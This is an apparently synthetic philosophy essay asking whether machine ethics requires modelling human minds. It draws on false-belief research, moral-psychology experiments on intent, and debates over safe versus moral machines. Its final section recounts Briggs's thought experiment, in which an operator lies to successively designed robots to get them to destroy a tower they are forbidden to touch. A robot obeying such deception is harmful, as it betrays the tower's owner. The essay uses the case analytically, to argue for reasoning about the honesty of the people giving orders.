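# Does Machine Ethics Need a Computational Theory of Mind?

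## What does it mean to base machine ethics on a theory of mind?

Machine ethics is the study of how people could build machines that act on moral considerations or reason about them. It concerns the machine's own conduct, such as what a care robot does when a patient refuses a pill or how a relief program ranks the people waiting for help. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns how people ought to use computers. Machine ethics took shape as a field in the early 2000s. Some of its researchers want working machines, and others mainly want to learn about ethics by trying to program it.

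Many machine ethicists hold that a machine cannot treat people well unless it has a working model of what they believe, want and feel. A few base machine ethics on the doctrine that thinking is a kind of computation. Both ideas go by the name "computational theory of mind", so they are easy to confuse.

Machine ethics is usually introduced through the philosopher James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), which separates machines that are safe by design from machines that reason about ethics. Moor calls the first kind *implicit ethical agents*. A cash machine checks the account and hands out the right sum, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot when the ground or another aircraft is too close. Neither device represents rights or duties, because the engineers did the moral thinking beforehand. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies the ethically relevant information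 in many kinds of situation, applies general principles to it, and works out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allows that the difference between the two kinds may sometimes be a matter of degree.

The lowest level of Moor's scheme includes any machine whose actions do good or harm, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The highest level consists of full ethical agents, typically normal adult humans, which have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents because he considered implicit ones too modest a goal and full ones too ambitious. Understanding other minds becomes pressing for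 explicit agents because they need information to apply their principles to, and much of it seems to concern people's mental states.

### One phrase, two meanings

Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, defines the computational theory of mind as the philosophical doctrine that the mind is a computing system. Alan Turing gave the classic description of such a system in 1936, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols one at a time by following a finite table of instructions. Computationalists don't think the mind works exactly like that. Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in a "language of thought", while connectionists prefer networks of simple units whose connections change as the network learns. Colombo therefore describes a cluster of positions rather than a single theory.

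The claim these positions share is meant literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that defenders think the mind is a computing system, not just similar to one, and that it runs on neurons rather than silicon. Philosophers also call this view computationalism. It is closely related to functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of. Philosophers often hold both views, but Fodor insisted on distinguishing them because computationalism is about mental processes, while functionalism is about what mental states are.

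In AI research, "computational theory of mind" usually means a program with some version of the human ability that psychologists call "theory of mind". *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes this ability as taking someone else's perspective and estimating their beliefs and desires. *TOMA* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) uses "computational theory of mind" in this sense in work on "hybrid intelligence", in which people and software agents collaborate. A researcher can build such a program without having an opinion on whether the human mind computes.

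"Computational theory of mind" can be read as a (computational theory) of mind or as a computational (theory of mind). Both readings are in current use. *Computational Theory of Mind for Effective Hybrid Intelligence* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Utrecht University, uses the phrase for software, while Colombo's encyclopedia entry, published the same year, uses it for the doctrine. The separate term *mind model* avoids this ambiguity. It means whatever inside a machine represents the mental states of others, which are their beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and experiences.

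### Mindreading and the story of Sally and Anne

The human ability is also called mindreading, a more neutral name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* points out that the term "theory of mind" prejudges how the ability works, which is a good reason to prefer "mindreading". Theory-theorists hold that people understand each other by applying a body of knowledge about minds, much of it unconscious, roughly as they apply everyday physics to falling objects. Simulation theorists hold instead that a person uses her own mind as a model of the other's, by imagining herself in the other's place and seeing what she would think or do. Some philosophers doubt that mindreading is as central to social life as both schools take it to be.

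The standard test of the ability is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In its best-known version, a child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the toy to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the toy.

The right answer is the basket. Sally did not see the move, so she still believes that the toy is where she left it, and she will act on that belief. To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of both where the toy is and where Sally thinks it is. The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If Anne had left the toy alone, a child with no notion of belief could have answered correctly by pointing at the toy. After the move, pointing at the toy means choosing the box, as many three-year-olds do. Children begin to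 pass at around four.

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Uta Frith and Alan Leslie gave the task to three groups of children. Among typically developing four-year-olds, 85% passed, as did 86% of children with Down syndrome, who were about ten and had an average IQ of 64. Only 20% of the autistic children passed, though they were about twelve and had an average IQ of 82. Low general intelligence cannot explain that pattern, since the group with the lowest IQ did as well as any. The result suggests that, in people at least, success at this kind of mindreading does not simply increase with general reasoning ability, so designers of ethical machines should not assume that a machine that reasons well will also have this skill.

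Leslie concluded that humans have a dedicated mechanism for reasoning about mental states. On his hypothesis, the mechanism produces a record with four parts: an agent, an attitude, the thing the attitude concerns, and a content. In Sally's case, these would be Sally, believes, the marble, and "it is in the basket". Such a record is close to something a programmer could store. But psychologists dispute what failure on the false-belief task means. Perner argues that three-year-olds do not yet grasp that a belief can misrepresent the world. Leslie argues that they have the concept of belief but cannot yet suppress the default assumption that other people's beliefs match reality. A wrong answer therefore does not settle whether the child lacks the concept or fails to use it, and anyone who gives the task to a machine faces the same difficulty.

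### Five claims

In July 2012, a congress in Birmingham marking the centenary of Alan Turing's birth included a symposium on mindreading and machine ethics called "Moral Cognition and Theory of Mind". Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello edited the proceedings. The ten papers, listed in AISB's *38th Annual Convention of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), range from moral emotions for autonomous agents to a theory of mind for ethical software. Another symposium at the congress, *The Machine Question*, addressed whether a machine could be a moral agent, which is a being that others can hold to moral requirements, or a moral patient, which is a being whose interests count. A special issue of the philosophy journal *Topoi* continued the discussion in 2013.

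The contributors defended at least five different claims, which are easier to understand if we imagine a household robot in the room with Sally and Anne.

1. **Some morally relevant facts are facts about minds.** Whether Anne was stealing, teasing or tidying up depends on what Anne meant to do.
2. **A machine must represent those facts to act rightly.** A robot with no record of what Sally believes has no way to see that Sally needs telling.
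3. **The machine's model must follow the way humans think.** The robot should work out Sally's belief, and judge Anne's conduct, by the kind of process that people use.
4. **Minds must in fact be computers.** The robot can succeed only if Sally's believing is itself a computation.
5. **The machine must itself have a mind.** Keeping accurate records about Sally is not enough; there must be someone there to understand them.

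It is possible to accept any one of these and refuse the next.

Hardly anyone rejects the first. Young and Waytz (2013), in *Mind attribution is for morality*, call reasoning about mental states crucial for moral evaluation. But their claim is about human judges and leaves open what a machine must contain. Whether a withdrawal from the cash machine is theft depends partly on whether the account's owner agreed to it, which is a fact about a mind. The machine still prevents a fair amount of theft by checking a code and a balance. It doesn't need to think about what owners want, because its designers already did. Briggs, however, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, one of the Birmingham papers, argues that this approach fails for robots that take spoken orders, because people can lie to them.

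Even if Briggs is right that the machine needs a mind model, the model could be quite unlike anything in a human head. Moor concedes that a robot without empathy would sometimes overlook what people need, and suggests giving it "a theory (a database) of human needs" and the behavioural signs to watch for. The robot would then understand people by inference, without feeling anything. Such a database might come from hospital records or millions of conversations, and nobody would need to check whether it matched human psychology. Bello and Selmer Bringsjord want more. In *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), published in *Topoi*, they plead for theories that respect the evidence on how humans actually make moral judgements.

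A program could reproduce human moral judgement, errors included, even if computationalism, the view that cognition is computation, is false. Meteorologists' programs follow the development of a storm stage by stage, and no one infers that the storm is computing anything. Some authors do rest their case on computationalism. In *Moral mechanisms*, Davenport reasons that if cognition is fundamentally computational, morality cannot belong to humans alone, since an equivalent cognitive system could exist in something other than a human being. This argument that machines could be moral has some force, but there may be other routes to the same conclusion. If Moor's database led a robot to treat people well, it would do so whether or not neurons compute.

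The last step, to a machine with a mind of its own, does not follow from computationalism either. Even if every mind is a computing system, not every computing system is a mind; payroll software, for example, is not. Moor defends mindless moral machines by analogy with chess. A chess program is not conscious, yet it plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. But the analogy assumes that acting well depends only on what the agent does, as good chess depends only on which moves the player makes. People disagree about that assumption. Steve Torrance, for example, titled his paper at the Birmingham congress "The Centrality of Machine Consciousness to Machine Ethics".

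The way people talk about machines doesn't settle whether machines have beliefs and desires. People say that a word processor "believes" a word is misspelt. Moor, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, recommends describing ethical robots in the same way, as if they had beliefs and desires, because such descriptions let us predict what complicated machines will do. One can adopt this "intentional stance" without taking a position on whether anything in the robot really believes or desires.

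Only some of the five claims build on one another. Requiring a humanlike mind model presupposes requiring a mind model, which presupposes that facts about minds matter morally. Computationalism is independent of the other claims. For example, someone could insist that a moral machine must have a mind, deny that minds are computers, and conclude that no program will ever qualify.

The claims affect each other at one point, and how they do so depends on how humans read minds. If theory-theorists are right, humans do it by applying a body of knowledge, and a machine could do the same without an inner life. If simulation theorists are right, humans use their own minds as the model. A machine that had to follow the human method would then need some mental states of its own, or at least working imitations of them, to stand in for Sally's.

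## Which moral judgements depend on what others think, want or feel?

Almost everyone agrees that some facts about minds are morally relevant, but moral theories differ over which facts and whose minds matter. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. To decide whether to blame the nurse, we have to find out what she believed was in the syringe, and to decide how bad the mistake was, we have to find out how the patient feels and what treatment he had agreed to. The table lists what a person or a machine would have to know to apply some of the main theories and doctrines.

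| Theory or doctrine | Whose mind | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Everyone the act affects | How much pleasure or pain each would feel, and for how long |
| Preference utilitarianism | Everyone the act affects | What each wants and how strongly, and often what each would want if better informed |
| Kant's humanity formula | The person on the receiving end | What she understands and could agree to, and what her own aims are |
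| Contractualism | People in each position that a rule affects | What reasons they have to object to the rule |
| Doctrine of double effect | The person acting | Whether he aims at the harm or only foresees it |
| Ordinary blame | The person acting | What he believed, what he should have realised, and what he could control |

### From pleasure to intention

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone it affects, and hedonistic utilitarians count only pleasure and pain. That makes theirs perhaps the easiest theory to program. In the mid-2000s Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote an ethical adviser called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each possible action and each person affected, a user types in how intense the pleasure or displeasure would be (from 2 down to −2), how long it would last and how probable it is. Jeremy multiplies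 the three numbers, adds up the results for everyone, and recommends the action with the highest total:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose care home staff ask Jeremy whether to play music for an hour in a room with two residents. One might love it (2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1). The other would very probably find it a little annoying (−1 × 1 × 0.9 = −0.9). The total is 0.1, compared with zero for silence, so Jeremy recommends music. If the chance that the first resident loves it were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the total would be −0.1 and Jeremy would recommend silence. Jeremy cannot determine which probability is right.

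The Andersons argued that a machine might follow the theory better than people do, since people guess instead of calculating, favour themselves and overlook options. But the machine can do so only once someone has given it information about people's feelings, and the Andersons treated collecting that information as a separate problem for AI research. A further problem is whether anyone can measure such feelings on a common scale.

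Preference utilitarians count what people want instead of what they feel. People can say what they want, but their wants depend on their beliefs. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. If a robot hands him the petrol, he doesn't get the gin he wants. Many preference utilitarians therefore count the preferences that people would have if they knew the facts. To apply that version, a machine has to identify what the man wants, detect his mistake, and infer what he would want if he weren't mistaken.

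Under Kant's humanity formula, people must never treat others merely as a means but always also as ends in themselves. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. The lender cannot agree to this treatment because he doesn't know he is being deceived. Anyone applying the formula therefore has to track what the other person has been led to believe. Kant also thought that people should, within limits, help others pursue their own ends, which requires finding out what those ends are. For example, two patients with the same illness may differ over whether they would rather live longer or keep a clear head.

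Contractualists need less knowledge of individuals. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every set of principles that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The reasons Scanlon has in mind for rejecting principles are those people have because of their position. Anyone trying to sleep has a reason to object to a rule that lets robots vacuum at night, and we can know this without knowing much about the sleeper. Moor's database of human needs might be enough for much of contractualist reasoning.

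According to the doctrine of double effect, whether an act is right can depend on what the person acting intends. Its defenders hold that someone may sometimes cause a harm he foresees, provided he aims at it neither as his goal nor as a means to it, and the good he achieves is important enough. For example, two doctors might give the same dose of morphine to two dying patients. One wants to relieve pain and foresees that the drug may shorten the patient's life, while the other wants to bring death sooner. The two injections could look the same on video. Most utilitarians would say the doctors' aims don't affect whether the injections were right, though the aims might matter a good deal to whether anyone should trust these doctors again.

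Ordinary people seem to draw the distinction too. Cushman and Young (2011) report that people judge harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect, and their evidence suggests that this is mainly because people see the first kind as more intentional. If the doctor is a machine, the intention in question is the machine's own, so its designers need a definition of what it would mean for a machine to intend something.

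### Lying, consent and promises

Some acts are defined partly by what people think, so judging them requires knowing about minds whichever moral theory one chooses. Lying is the clearest case. A person lies when she asserts something she believes to be false, usually to get someone else to believe it. Suppose Anne moves Sally's toy to the box, then tells Sally it is in the basket. Anne is lying. If Sally believes her and repeats the statement to a friend, it is just as false, but Sally has made an honest mistake. A program that only compared statements with facts would treat the two alike. On most accounts, Anne would still be lying if someone had secretly put the toy back in the basket, making her statement true.

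Consent also depends on more than outward behaviour. Some philosophers think consent is a mental state, and others think it is an act, such as signing a form. But even the second group generally agree that a signature is not valid consent if the surgeon misled the patient about the operation or the patient was too frightened to refuse. A hospital robot that finds a signature therefore has the usual evidence of consent, but the consent may still be invalid.

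To promise, a speaker has to communicate that she is binding herself to do something, and the hearer has to understand her that way. She needn't intend to keep her word, since an insincere promise is still a promise. It is often easier to tell whether she later breaks it. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mental states* that in contract law, a party who fails to perform is generally liable whatever he intended. So a machine might be able to detect a broken promise by checking a calendar, though it could not tell from the calendar alone that a promise had been made.

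### The powder in the coffee

Psychologists have tested how much these mental facts count when people judge each other. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, wrote stories that varied separately what a person believed and what happened. In the best-known one, Grace is touring a chemical factory with a co-worker, and she makes the co-worker coffee and adds white powder from a nearby container. The versions differ in whether the powder is sugar or poison and in which of the two Grace thinks it is. The four combinations are an ordinary cup of coffee, a murder, a failed attempt at murder and a fatal accident.

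The attempt and the accident are the informative cases because what Grace believed would happen differs from what did happen. Liane Young (2011) reports in *How We Read People's Moral Minds* that most participants thought the attempt seriously wrong even though the co-worker was unharmed. They tended to excuse Grace when she killed by mistake.

*Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms* (2017) reports the same pattern among 49 people. Intent and outcome both strongly affected ratings, and intent had a somewhat larger effect. Intent accounted for 82% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain, and outcome accounted for 72% by the same measure. A bad outcome also made more difference when the agent meant well than when she meant harm.

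Young and her colleagues suspected that the outcome mattered, even when Grace meant no harm, because her beliefs differed between the stories. She holds a false belief in the fatal accident but a true one in the ordinary story. So they wrote another version in which Grace mistakes poison for sugar, but the co-worker forgets to drink the coffee and nobody is hurt. People judged this Grace more like the one who kills by accident than like the one who serves sugar. They thought her false belief somewhat unjustified, and blamed her a little for holding it. A machine that judged as people do would therefore have to assess whether Grace had good reason to believe the powder was sugar, as well as record that she believed it.

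Young also describes experiments that interfered with people's ability to represent beliefs. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear, responds selectively to information about what others think. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses, participants became more lenient towards failed attempts and harsher towards accidents. They still judged attempts worse than accidents, so the disruption only weakened the influence of belief. Stimulating a nearby region made no difference. These experiments are better evidence than the ratings alone that moral judgements depend on mindreading, because the researchers interfered with mindreading and the judgements changed.

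Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind and between the eyes that is involved in emotion, had a more dramatic effect. All nine patients with this damage judged failed attempts to harm someone less wrong than accidents. Young suggests that they may be unable to produce a normal emotional response to another person's harmful intention.

### Wrongness and punishment

The weight people give to mental states depends on the moral question they are answering. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, imagines two men who drive home drunk from a bar in Massachusetts and lose control of their cars. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other hits a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet few people would give them the same sentence.

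Cushman tested the difference with stories in which he varied what an agent believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. The versions differ in whether Jenny expects the heat to burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether the partner is burned or lets go in time. Cushman wrote eight versions of each of eight stories and showed them to volunteers on a website, and 160 people answered each question. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

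| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected judgements of wrongness but considerably affected judgements of blame and punishment. Belief also outweighed desire on every question. Cushman finds this intuitive: someone who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisoned does wrong even if she has no wish to hurt him, but someone who hopes the cake is poisoned without believing it does no wrong.

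In a further experiment, the partner lets go of Jenny's metal but then picks up another hot piece and gets burned anyway. People blamed and punished Jenny less in this case than when her partner escaped unhurt, even if Jenny had been trying to burn her. Cushman explains this odd result by proposing two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the mind behind it. When the first process leads people to a different cause, they tend to clear Jenny, whatever she intended. Later researchers have put more weight on carelessness. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people who hear of a severe harm tend to infer that the agent was negligent, although outcomes also affect punishment directly.

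Given these results, a system trained on people's answers to "How wrong was it?" would probably learn to rely mainly on beliefs and desires. It would learn to give the outcome a good deal more weight if the raters had instead answered "How much should she be punished?" about the same stories.

People's moral judgements can also affect whether they see an outcome as intentional. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes Joshua Knobe's story of a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after being told that it will also harm the environment, which he says he doesn't care about. Of the people who read this version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Other participants read a version in which the programme would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, and 77% of them said that he did *not* help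 it intentionally. Researchers have replicated this result repeatedly but disagree about its explanation. If people do sometimes decide that an outcome was bad before they decide whether it was intended, a machine that learned to recognise intentions from human descriptions would also learn some moral opinions.

### Knowing a belief and giving it weight

A person can understand what someone else believes and still give that belief little weight. Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, gave a false-belief task to 13 autistic adults with an average IQ of 120 and to 13 non-autistic adults. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and together they answered about 93% of the false-belief questions correctly. The same autistic adults and a new comparison group of 15 then judged stories like Grace's.

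The two groups gave similar ratings to harmless acts, failed attempts and deliberate harm, but the autistic participants judged accidents less permissible. The comparison group rated attempts as clearly worse than accidents, while the autistic group did not reliably distinguish them. The autistic group had only 13 people, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference between the two in that group. The harsher judgement of accidents is better supported, since the groups differed significantly on it.

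Moran and colleagues interpret this result as a lasting difficulty with using information about other minds, which simple false-belief tasks miss because people can reason well enough to pass them despite it. They acknowledge, however, that their stories have no correct answers. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants may have had different priorities and thought that people ought to take more care. They also report that autistic people judge much as others do when a story makes the agent's mental state very prominent. Whichever explanation is right, people who test machines can't assume that a program that correctly names Grace's false belief whenever it is asked will take that belief into account when deciding what to do about Grace.

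Kupfer and colleagues describe a similar effect in experiments where participants judged harmful acts while doing another demanding task. These participants could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they condemned the accidents more harshly than people who could concentrate.

### Where intentions count for less

Most of this evidence comes from Western, industrialised societies. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented stories to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or gardeners. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In each story, someone hit another person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others he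 acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

Across all ten societies, intent or motive made the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale about five times as high. The odds were about 20 times as high for theft and 7 times for poisoning, but only 1.5 times for the food taboo. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa and had no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Parts of the Pacific have norms against speculating about other people's reasons, which may help explain the result on Yasawa.

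The people of Yasawa did take some reasons into account. Like people in the other nine societies, they judged a blow much less severely if the person struck in self-defence or had to push someone aside to reach water to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles also strongly excused someone who attacked because he wrongly believed he was breaking up a fight, but people on Yasawa did not excuse him at all. No society excused a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that this was praiseworthy.

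In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that the study had serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. The samples were small, with about 32 people per society and four of these stories per person, so finding no effect in one society is weak evidence that there is none. The variation across all ten societies is harder to dismiss. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons for action affect moral judgement everywhere, but to a degree that varies with the society and the kind of offence.

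The small effect for food taboos fitted an earlier proposal by Young and Saxe (2011), who questioned whether intent matters in all moral judgements. Several early studies also found that people paid less attention to intent when an act was disgusting than when it was harmful. But Kupfer and colleagues report that when researchers later gave participants equally clear information about intent in both kinds of story, intent mattered equally in both, even in Iran, where purity is an important moral value.

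Legal systems also vary in how much weight they give to mental states. Criminal courts usually have to establish what the accused intended or knew, but many lesser offences carry strict liability, so a court can convict without proof of a guilty mind. Kupfer and colleagues note that lawmakers tend to choose strict liability where mental states are hard to prove or an activity is especially dangerous. The standard can also change over time. Many British and American jurisdictions used to excuse an owner the first time a dog bit someone, since the owner could not have known that it was dangerous, but many now hold the owner responsible from the first bite.

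### From how people judge to how a machine should act

These findings might not show how a machine *should* judge. Some philosophers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, insist that no fact about human psychology can by itself show what is right. This seems correct, at least for the numbers. Belief explains 62% of the variation in Cushman's wrongness ratings, but that is not the weight belief deserves, and different stories would have produced a different figure.

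There are also good reasons not to copy human judgement in every respect. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study of strongly partisan Americans, who gave less weight to an excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party. People also reverse their preferences when the wording changes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most preferred the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and most rejected it when it was described as letting 400 die. A machine that imitated people closely enough would reproduce both effects.

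But the objection doesn't affect the claim that some morally relevant facts are mental, which doesn't depend on the experiments. A utilitarian who has never heard of Grace still has to find out whether the residents like music. Anne would be lying to Sally even if everyone on Yasawa and in Los Angeles thought her beliefs were irrelevant. The experiments add information about the people a machine will deal with. If a care robot in Los Angeles reported a nurse's honest mistake in the same terms as deliberate harm, the staff would think it unjust and probably stop trusting its reports. Its designers ought to consider that consequence, whatever moral theory they hold.

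Much of this research concerns the minds of wrongdoers. Kupfer and colleagues focus on the wrongdoer's mind because it is the best-studied way that mental states affect moral judgement, though they recognise that the other person's consent and capacity for suffering matter too. A care robot seldom has to decide how much punishment someone deserves. More often it has to decide whether to wake a patient, repeat a question or leave someone alone, which mostly requires knowing what the patient feels, understands and wants.

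## Can a machine act rightly on rules that never mention minds?

A lift door has a sensor that stops it from closing on people. The door should stay open whether the person in the doorway is confused, in a hurry or waiting for a friend, so the sensor doesn't need to detect which. Many machines work this way. Even if right and wrong often depend on what people think and want, a machine might do well enough with rules about things it can detect, as long as its designers choose the rules carefully.

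Strict-liability laws, which require no guilty mind, can take this form too. Where selling alcohol to a minor is a strict-liability offence, a checkout machine that refuses every sale without valid proof of age will probably follow the law more reliably than a cashier who judges age by appearance. The machine needs no information about what the buyer or the seller believes.

### Safe machines or moral machines?

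In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that designers should aim for safety and leave moral reasoning out. Engineers have long made dangerous devices safer by adding features such as the guard on a lawn mower, or by limiting where people use them. A machine can also assist with life-and-death decisions without making them. The program Corti, for example, analyzes emergency calls for patterns of speech and breathing that suggest a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. Even an unpredictable program can be harmless if its task is narrow enough. AlphaGo's designers couldn't foresee its next move in the board game Go, but it could only place stones on a board.

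Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that designers know what to teach a moral machine. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its built-in breathalyser stops it from starting. They think questions like whether the car should start are too hard to settle in advance, and they propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. But the example also counts against their own approach, because the breathalyser lock is a simple safety device that responds to something observable, and it traps the woman with her attacker.

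Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that some machines need moral reasoning as well as safety. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe. But a robot that is merely safe would avoid pushing people into a river without rescuing someone who had fallen in. Safety also doesn't settle whom a robotic triage nurse should treat when there is too little medicine for everyone, or whether to make a patient take a pill she has refused when that is the safest course. Keeping a human in charge helps only if there is time to ask one, which a self-driving car in an emergency does not have. Designers also can't always narrow the machine's task. Self-driving cars would be easier to build if they had roads to themselves, but people would then have to drive themselves everywhere else, which Formosa and Ryan expect would lead to more deaths.

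Formosa and Ryan suggest that regulators could hold manufacturers or owners legally responsible for what self-driving cars do, just as dog owners are responsible for dogs they can't fully control. This would settle who pays after a crash, but the car would still need some way to decide where to turn.

Their case for moral reasoning is strong, but it doesn't yet show that a machine needs a model of minds. In one of their examples, a car that can't avoid a crash counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because that maximises happiness. The car applies a moral principle, though crudely, using only a head count. A triage robot could likewise rank patients by blood loss and chance of survival. A patient refusing a pill is a harder case. She may have decided against the treatment, think she already took the pill this morning, or believe that the robot is poisoning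 her. She pushes the pill away the same way each time, but the robot should probably accept her decision in the first case, correct her in the second and call a nurse in the third.

### The robot and the soda cans

The pill case is difficult because respecting a patient's choices is already a principle about her mind. Briggs reaches a similar conclusion from a rule that doesn't mention minds. He imagines a robot in a room with several towers of coloured soda cans. It must not knock down any tower that doesn't belong to its operator. Briggs made the rule trivial to apply so that any mistake would have to come from the robot's information. The red tower belongs to someone who isn't there. The operator owns the others and wants the red one down.

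The first version, M1, refuses when the operator says "knock down the red tower". But M1 also obeys simple movement commands, so when the operator turns it to face the red tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans. Nobody had told M1 that going straight would destroy the tower. A programmer can easily add that rule, but then the operator can use a tower hidden behind another, or one that will topple into its neighbour. If M1 can also throw things and repaint towers, it needs a very long list of rules.

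This is a version of the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969, when they noticed that a program reasoning in logic needs statements about everything an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Philosophers now use the name more broadly, for the difficulty of finding the few consequences that matter without checking all the rest. Briggs illustrates it with a story by Daniel Dennett, in which a robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out with it. Its successor, R1D1, works out the consequences of its actions before it moves, and is still proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. The designers then build R2D1, which can identify irrelevant consequences and ignore them,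 but its bomb goes off while it is listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

A robot alone with the cans would face the frame problem too, so the problem isn't specifically about minds. A hostile operator makes the problem worse because he can look for a chain of events that the programmers forgot. Briggs suggests that the robot could track how far it trusts its operator and check orders more thoroughly when that trust is low. Today's language models can often supply the everyday knowledge that M1 lacked, such as that falling cans knock over other cans. This part of the argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2012, but the same isn't true of the part about lies.

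The next version, GI-1 (short for "gullible idiot"), has the missing rules about movement but accepts whatever the operator says as true. Most systems that converse with people do the same, since someone booking a flight has no reason to lie about the destination. When the operator tells GI-1 that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, GI-1 knocks the tower down.

GI-2 can test its own sensors and relies on them over the operator's word, so this trick fails. The operator then says that the tower's owner has just given it to him. Ownership isn't visible, so GI-2's sensors can't disprove this claim, and GI-2 knocks the tower down.

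The last version, GI/PS-1 ("gullible idiot/paranoid skeptic"), stops believing the operator as soon as he orders something forbidden. Briggs's operator can't fool it and gives up, though a craftier operator might have claimed the tower before giving the order, while the robot still believed him. But ordinary users complain that the robot keeps becoming useless. One of them forgot which tower was which, gave a forbidden order by mistake, and couldn't explain because the robot no longer believed what the user said.

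To treat this user differently from the hostile operator, Briggs argues, the robot has to establish three facts:

1. The operator knows that it is wrong to knock down a tower he doesn't own.
2. He realises that his command will destroy such a tower.
3. Knowing both, he still wants the robot to carry it out.

All three are facts about the operator's mind. The rule about cans doesn't mention minds, but a robot that gets its information from people needs to know about their minds to apply the rule sensibly.

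### Restrict the task, ask the person or call a human

GI/PS-1 keeps its rule, at least against the operator in the story, but it cannot both keep the rule and remain useful to honest people who make mistakes. This is a weaker result than showing that a machine without a mind model must do wrong, and designers have several ways to respond to it.

Designers could let the robot knock down only the towers listed under the operator's name in an electronic register, which the towers' owners keep and the operator can't alter. His claims about gifts would then make no difference, and an honest mistake would lead to one refusal instead of a permanent breakdown in communication. Banks similarly rely on signed mandates instead of a caller's word. But a genuine gift wouldn't count until someone recorded it. The register also works only because people have already settled the mental facts, such as whether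 the owner meant to give the tower away, and entered the result in a form that a machine can read. Other mental facts, such as whether a patient still wants her pill, aren't kept in any register.

The robot could also ask. In Briggs's example, it replies to "go straight" by pointing out that this would knock down the red tower, and the operator says "Oh, right. Sorry..." Asking works well for mistakes, because the user has every reason to answer truthfully, but badly for lies, because the robot has to judge the user's honesty from what the user says. Briggs doesn't claim to have solved this, but he points to research by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on doctors whose patients may be faking pain to obtain drugs. The doctor considers several explanations of what the patient says, such as ignorance or bad intent, and tests them against each other, but a machine that did this would be using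 a model of the speaker's mind.

The remaining option is to hand the case to a human. Briggs mentions roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal to let an operator override a military robot's ethical controls after entering credentials, so that reviewers can later see who did it. The record might deter some people. In the room with the cans, however, the person with the override would be the one who wants the tower knocked down. Handing over the decision helps if the person who receives it is more trustworthy than the person giving the orders and can answer in time.

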